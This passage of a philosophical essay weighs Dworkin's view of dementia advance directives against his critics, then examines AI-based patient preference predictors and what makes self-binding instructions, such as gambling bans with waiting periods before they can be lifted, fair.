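The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that others should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten the deaths of patients who can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that people often overestimate how much illness or disability will reduce their well-being. Many patients with dementia adapt, forget the values behind their directives and come to care about other things. She wants doctors and families to consider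 how each option would affect the patient now, and to reject any that would be painful or distressing.

Dresser's point about forecasting is stronger against some directives than others. If a woman refuses treatment because she expects to be miserable, and she turns out to be as happy as Margo, her directive rests on a mistake. But she might instead write that she would refuse treatment even if she were happy, because she doesn't want her life to end that way. This second directive doesn't rest on a mistaken forecast, so only this one forces a choice between Dworkin's view and Dresser's.

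The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questions whether Margo's opinions are all in the past. She argues that people with quite advanced Alzheimer's can still value things, in the sense that they think they are right to care about them and their self-respect depends on them. Carter suggests that Dworkin could dismiss such values as inauthentic, like opinions expressed on a hallucinogenic drug. But unlike Alzheimer's, a drug wears off, and the person can then disown what he said. Carter herself adapts Christman's idea that a desire is one's own if one isn't alienated from it. She concludes that others should overrule the directive in simple cases, where a painless treatment would save the life of someone like Margo.

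I think Dresser and Carter have the better argument about Margo. Following the directive would take away everything she now enjoys, and she will never be able to be glad that someone followed it. Dworkin's strongest reply is that if such directives were ignored, people who dread such an ending would lose control over something that matters a great deal to them while they are well.

### Predicting wishes from old messages

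Many patients leave no directive, so relatives have to guess what they would want. Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that relatives misjudge the patient's preference about a third of the time in hypothetical cases. To help them, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed the preference predictor that Villiger criticised in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Developers would make it by further training a large language model on one patient's emails, posts and medical records.

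*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites an early prototype, built with somewhat different methods, that was right up to 70.6 percent of the time, which is at least as good as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. The public may welcome such tools. In a survey described in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025), 78.9 percent of 1,169 people would want a preference predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide.

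*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) gives an example in which the model could miss a change of mind. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she expressed this view in many posts and messages. Recently she told a close friend that she was having doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. Then a car crash left her unconscious. A model trained on all her messages would probably answer that she wants life support, because she expressed that view far more often. Giving recent messages extra weight might not help, since she was expressing both views in the same months.

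Marchegiani proposes that an AI system search for what Alice actually wrote and show each statement with its date, source and context. Alice's relatives could then see that her doubts were recent and that she had confided them to a friend. They would also learn what Alice had been hiding from them, and Marchegiani accepts that her proposal is worse for privacy.

Searching a person's messages can't reveal a change of mind that happened after the messages stopped. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably, and warns that a model may predict what a patient thinks about a future illness but not what the future person will want. Bishop objects that predictors rely on static data and can't allow for spiritual insight or the influence of love. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives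 rely on static memories too. Their reply holds for a daughter who hasn't visited for years, but not for one who sits with her mother every afternoon and can notice that her mother has come to enjoy her life. Earp and colleagues do recommend asking patients about their current attitudes where possible, and they intend the predictor to support human judgement.

They also define the predictor's target as the preferences the patient held when last autonomous, so missing a later change isn't an error. This takes Dworkin's side on whose wishes count but doesn't meet his main condition. He thinks precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision about the patient's present circumstances, and that it isn't enough for refusing treatment to fit her earlier habits. Drawing on the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, Funer and Hempeler make the related point that signing a directive is an act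 of will, like giving consent, whereas a prediction is only evidence of what someone would have chosen.

The same distinction applies to a delivery app. Our vegetarian gave it an instruction if she once told it to refuse her any meat for three months. If the app has only her ten years of lentil orders, it may predict that she would have wanted it to refuse the steak, but she never asked it to.

### What makes a self-binding instruction fair

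The person restricted by a binding wish has to write it herself. Gambling operators and relatives can also ban people, and may have good reason to, but such bans are protection and need a different justification. She should also be free from pressure when she writes it. One opponent in the bipolar survey described a very controlling family and was frightened of being committed to a plan forever. Remorse can also distort judgement, as Rainer's radical phases suggest. A gambling service could impose a short ban at once and ask the person to confirm a week later before extending it to five years.

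An instruction is easier to justify if it covers a specific act in conditions that others can recognise, such as betting online or refusing medication during a manic episode. "Don't let me give up my ideals" is much harder to justify, because following it would mean treating every change of mind as a lapse.

How long a binding wish should last depends on what it guards against. It may need to hold for only an evening against a craving, but for years against a gambling problem. People tend to underestimate how much they will change, which is a reason to prefer shorter terms they can renew. Automatic renewal helps a gambler who would never get round to signing up again, but it should come with a reminder before the chance to cancel passes.

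She also needs a way to revoke it that she can't easily use during a craving, such as repeating the request after a wait. Suppose a tenth of requests to lift a ban on steak reflect a change of mind, and the rest are cravings. If 95 percent of the changes of mind but only 5 percent of the cravings last until the next day, then 68 percent of people who repeat the request that day have changed their minds. If 95 percent of the changes of mind and 1 percent of the cravings last a week, the figure rises to 91 percent. The wait has a fixed end, like a hold on a suspicious payment, and she doesn't have to explain herself to anyone.

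Waiting doesn't help someone who can no longer make a considered request. A person who signs a directive about dementia could instead give someone else the power to set it aside, and say whether her being happy with dementia should be a reason to do so.
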